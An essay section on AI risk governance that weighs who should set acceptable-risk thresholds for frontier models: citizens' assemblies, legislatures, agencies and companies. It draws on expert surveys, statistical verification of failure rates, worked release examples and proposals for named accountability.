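Governments and companies can usually ignore a mini-public. In 2020 a French citizens' convention of 150 people made 149 proposals on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three and his government later weakened many others. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam similarly found, in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, that online participation can attract many people without giving them real influence if no institution commits to acting on the results.

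Landemore does not expect a global text on AI to be enforceable, and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint research or chip supplies. These pressures could influence governments over many years, but would do little to deter a developer deciding whether to release a model next month.

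A government can make a citizens' panel's verdict count by committing in advance to follow it, as South Korea did, or by holding a referendum on the panel's recommendation. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitution's existing restrictions on abortion in 2017, and voters agreed the next year by about two to one. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for AI companies, with milestones for how democratic their decisions are. Outsiders could use the scale to tell a consultation from a real transfer of power.

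A good argument against making a mini-public's verdict binding is that its members are not elected, and voters cannot remove them if they accept too much risk. Trial jurors are not accountable to voters either, but they decide single cases under laws that a legislature has made, whereas an assembly that set a tolerance for AI risk would be making the law.

An assembly could still limit what officials may do if the legislature gave it that role. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes that citizens set those limits before an emergency, because there may be no time to deliberate during one. If a developer then reported that a new model might be critically dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, officials would already have limits to apply. Assemblies could also examine afterwards whether an institution had acted legitimately.

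## Dividing the decision among several bodies

No single institution meets all five criteria for setting a risk tolerance. Developers know the most about their models, legislatures have the best mandate, and agencies have permanent staff who can inspect and judge models. Governments could therefore split the decision and give each body the part it does best. How well this works depends on which parts they separate and who makes the final decision on each.

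### What experts prefer

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts in September and October 2024 how such thresholds should work. They invited 379 people, most of them from a network that advises the OECD, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five statements were about who should set thresholds:

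| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts disagreed with sole control by companies more than with any other statement in the survey. One likely reason is that they strongly agreed (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They also favoured input from the public (0.66), but less than input from academics (1.43) or the companies themselves (1.12). Some warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

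Support for panels is hard to interpret because the option includes almost everyone. People who want governments to dominate and people who want companies to dominate could both agree with it. The statement doesn't specify how many seats each group would get or what would happen if the panel split. If companies held half the seats, the panel might choose a very different tolerance than if they held a tenth.

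The experts preferred accredited outsiders (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or companies (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold, and they wanted governments to be able to enforce the consequences (1.46). Together, their answers amount to a division of labour in which a panel sets the threshold, independent assessors check systems against it and the state enforces it.

Only 126 to 128 people answered the survey's questions about who should set thresholds. The questions covered thresholds of every kind, including limits on computing power, so some participants may have been thinking of technical tests rather than an acceptable probability of disaster. The survey also didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative.

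### Companies now, regulators later

Koessler and colleagues seem to recommend something close to the option that scored −1.03, although Jonas Schuett is an author of both papers. They want companies to define risk thresholds now, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when deciding whether to release a model. They want regulators' risk thresholds to inform these decisions directly over time. They argue that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company.

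The survey's statement gave companies sole control for the time being, whereas Koessler and colleagues would let regulators check a company's estimates and perhaps veto a release. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Koessler and colleagues also accept thresholds set by companies as a second-best option when the alternative is having none. However, they don't say when regulators should take over. A company that benefits from the interim arrangement has little reason to end it, so a legislature that adopted this plan would do well to set a date for the handover.

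Their paper also gives a reason to divide the work of estimating risk. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and about weaknesses in society's defences. Estimating the risk of misuse requires both kinds of information. The government is better placed to estimate how many groups will attempt an attack, and the company is better placed to estimate how much its model would help them.

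### Responsibility for a risk and authority over it

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Governance bodies, such as regulators, and developers of general-purpose AI received median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while people affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3.

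These scores support giving both developers and governments much of the work, but they don't show that either should set the tolerance. They measure responsibility for addressing the risks, not authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence. A factory owner who pollutes a river has all three, but that doesn't entitle the owner to decide how clean the river must be.

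The public's low score is equally weak evidence against giving people a say. One expert explained that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible would misplace accountability. But people who can't make a model safer may still have a right to limit the danger it puts them in.

### Three ways to divide the work

**A public body sets the failure rate and engineers verify it.** This is the two-stage scheme that Levy and Perl illustrate with an automatic braking system. It works as follows:

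1. The authority publishes the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, under which the system must work.
2. Engineers test the system on a random sample of inputs, add disturbances such as glare or a scratched lens, and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate.
3. The system passes only if this upper bound is no higher than δ. After a significant update, it has to pass again.

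Levy and Perl insist that an authority can't leave δ to the developer or derive it from engineering. They say it must come from a public process that the authority can defend to the people affected, but they don't specify what kind of process. They let developers help choose ε, which gives a company some influence over how strict the test is. For example, a braking system is more likely to pass if ε leaves out heavy rain.

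The choice of δ also determines how much evidence the engineers need. The scheme limits sampling error with a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Even if the system never fails a test, the number of samples, n, needed to show with confidence 1 − α that its failure rate is no higher than δ is:

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

At 99% confidence, testing a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 2.3 million samples. Testing the aviation limit of 1 in a billion, which Levy and Perl use in their example, would require about 2.3 billion billion. Other statistical methods need far fewer samples, but still billions. If an authority sets a limit that nobody can test, someone else will have to decide what evidence is good enough, and will largely determine how much risk the public bears.

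Engineers can't measure the rate of AI catastrophes by sampling them, but they could measure how often a safeguard fails, such as what share of dangerous requests get past a filter. The authority would then have to work out which failure rate corresponds to a tolerable risk of catastrophe. It would also need a different test for deliberate attacks, since attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

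**A government sets outer limits and companies decide the details within them.** Britain regulates nuclear power roughly this way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a looser version, in which governments define basic requirements and the boundaries of responsibility, and what each company must do depends on how much control it has over models and applications.

The experts in the 2024 survey were neutral about governments and companies setting thresholds together, even though the survey statement used outer bounds as its example. They were more positive (0.90) about requiring companies to keep reducing risks that are already below an unacceptable level until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate. The second statement may have been easier to support because it didn't specify who would set the unacceptable level.

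A legal maximum on risk immediately makes people safer only if it is stricter than what companies would choose anyway. If every company already keeps its risk below 1 in 1,000 a year, a maximum of 1 in 100 changes nothing at first, though it would prevent companies from later letting their risk rise above that level. The EU's code of practice sets no such maximum.

**A mini-public advises and a legislature votes.** An agency could prepare several possible limits, with estimates of the deaths each might prevent and the benefits it might delay. The mini-public would question the analysts, compare the options and recommend one. The legislature would then adopt it or explain publicly why it chose another.

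This would provide the public process that Levy and Perl call for but don't describe. A legislature could still ignore the advice, but it would have to do so openly.

A process like this needs a body with the authority to adopt its result. Ziosi and colleagues list defining acceptable risk as an open problem for developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public. Those groups could develop good criteria, but none can make a limit binding on every company.

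### One model under four arrangements

Suppose analysts estimate that a new model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, but think the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500. The table shows what might happen under four arrangements, using invented limits.

| Arrangement | Limit, and who chose it | Estimate used, and who chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
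| A company decides alone | 1 in 1,000 (company) | 1 in 5,000 (company) | Release |
| A government sets an outer bound and the company fills it in | Outer bound of 1 in 1,000 (government), tightened to 1 in 2,000 (company) | 1 in 5,000 (company) | Release |
| A public body sets the level and engineers verify it | 1 in 1,000 (public body) | 1 in 500 (public body) | No release |
| A mini-public advises and a legislature votes | 1 in 10,000 (legislature) | 1 in 5,000 (agency) | No release |

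The company acting alone and the public body chose the same limit but reached opposite results. The company compared the limit with the middle estimate. The public body required engineers to show that even the highest plausible estimate was within the limit, and that estimate, 1 in 500, was twice the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The legislature's limit is the strictest of the four, but it could still allow a release. In this example, the statute doesn't specify which estimate to use, so the agency decides. If a new agency head preferred the lowest plausible figure, 1 in 50,000, the model would pass easily, even though the legislature hadn't changed its limit and the model was no safer.

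Under the second arrangement, a middle estimate can mislead even if everyone is honest. Suppose the analysts consider 1 in 50,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 equally likely. The chance of a catastrophe is then the average of the three, about 1 in 1,350. This is nearly four times the middle estimate, because the highest figure raises the average much more than the lowest one reduces it. At that risk, the model exceeds the company's own limit of 1 in 2,000 but is still within the government's outer bound, so the company could loosen its limit and release the model legally.

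Under the third arrangement, the company could win approval by reducing the uncertainty. If further tests lowered the highest plausible estimate to 1 in 1,200, the model would pass unchanged. This gives the company a good reason to pay for research, but also a reason to argue for a narrower range than the evidence supports. The engineers who check the range should therefore not depend on the company for their income.

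In this example, the choice of estimate affects the result only if the limit lies between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500. Under all three estimates, a limit of 1 in 100 would allow the model and a limit of 1 in 100,000 would block it. But estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that many of the limits a legislature might seriously consider will fall inside that range.

Choosing which risk estimate to use is also a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between blocking a model that is safe enough and allowing one that is too dangerous, and they favour a larger safety margin when the harm is severe and irreversible. Whoever has the authority to set the limit should therefore also decide how to treat the range of estimates.

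Someone also has to decide what happens when a model exceeds the limit. The survey's experts were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether unreliable estimates were a reason not to use risk thresholds as a strict rule for blocking models. Koessler and colleagues think that for now an estimate above the limit should inform a decision but not determine it, for example by triggering more tests or a notice to the regulator. That is reasonable while estimates are poor, but it lets somebody waive the limit, and if the company has that power, it still sets the tolerance in practice.

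### Who answers for a divided decision?

The main objection to dividing the decision is that it makes blame hard to assign. Suppose the agency in the fourth arrangement uses the lowest estimate, the company releases the model, and a catastrophe follows. The citizens can say that they only gave advice, the legislators that they set a strict limit, the agency that it relied on the analysts, and the company that it obeyed the law.

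*No One to Blame* (2026) lists ways AI accountability fails, including responsibility so diluted that no single person or body has to answer for the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a "many-hands problem" under the EU's AI Act, because the companies that develop, deploy and operate AI agents each know and control only part of the system. It suggests that the AI Office or another central body pool the information these companies already collect.

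*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that dividing responsibility among several bodies can provide layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses, but can also leave nobody responsible. It warns that developers' and governments' safeguards could weaken together, because competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

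Leaving the decision to one body would not necessarily make that body accountable. The public can identify the executives who release a frontier model, but the people at risk can't remove them. A legislature is easier to hold to account, but it can't judge every model itself, so some division of the decision is hard to avoid.

Blame is most likely to be unclear when several bodies make the same decision together. If the law gives each decision to one body, it is usually possible to tell who was at fault. In the example, the statute could require the head of the agency to choose the estimate, give written reasons and sign the decision. After a disaster, investigators would know who had chosen 1 in 50,000 and why. This objection applies more strongly to the panels that experts preferred in the 2024 survey, because their members would decide jointly. A panel could avoid much of the problem by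 recommending a level and leaving the final choice to a legislature.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) develop this reply. They observe that different people now hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and that no structure connects these people. They want every consequential decision to have a named owner and a written record that starts before anyone acts on the decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, and eventually what happened. A supervisor with the power to stop the activity would read the full record, and the public would see a summary.

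Naming the individuals responsible for a decision could make them too cautious. An official could block every model to avoid blame, just as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. An official who stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings in writing could defend a decision that ended badly.

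*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) addresses the harder case of several companies contributing to one risk. It would keep one party primarily responsible but also hold suppliers and developers to account according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is fairer than blaming a single company for everything, though a court or regulator would still have to decide each party's share of the responsibility.

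It is uncertain how well named responsibility would work for AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, such as referees in football and automatic halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as one simple rule that somebody adopted without waiting for others. Because these mechanisms survived, they don't reveal how many other simple rules failed. The first step they ask of AI companies, publishing who makes company decisions, is also voluntary. Contracts or laws with real consequences would come later.

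A named person also needs power over the decision. *No One to Blame* counts responsibility without authority as another way accountability fails. If the head of the agency had to sign for an estimate but could not inspect the model or reject the company's figures, the signature would mostly protect the company.
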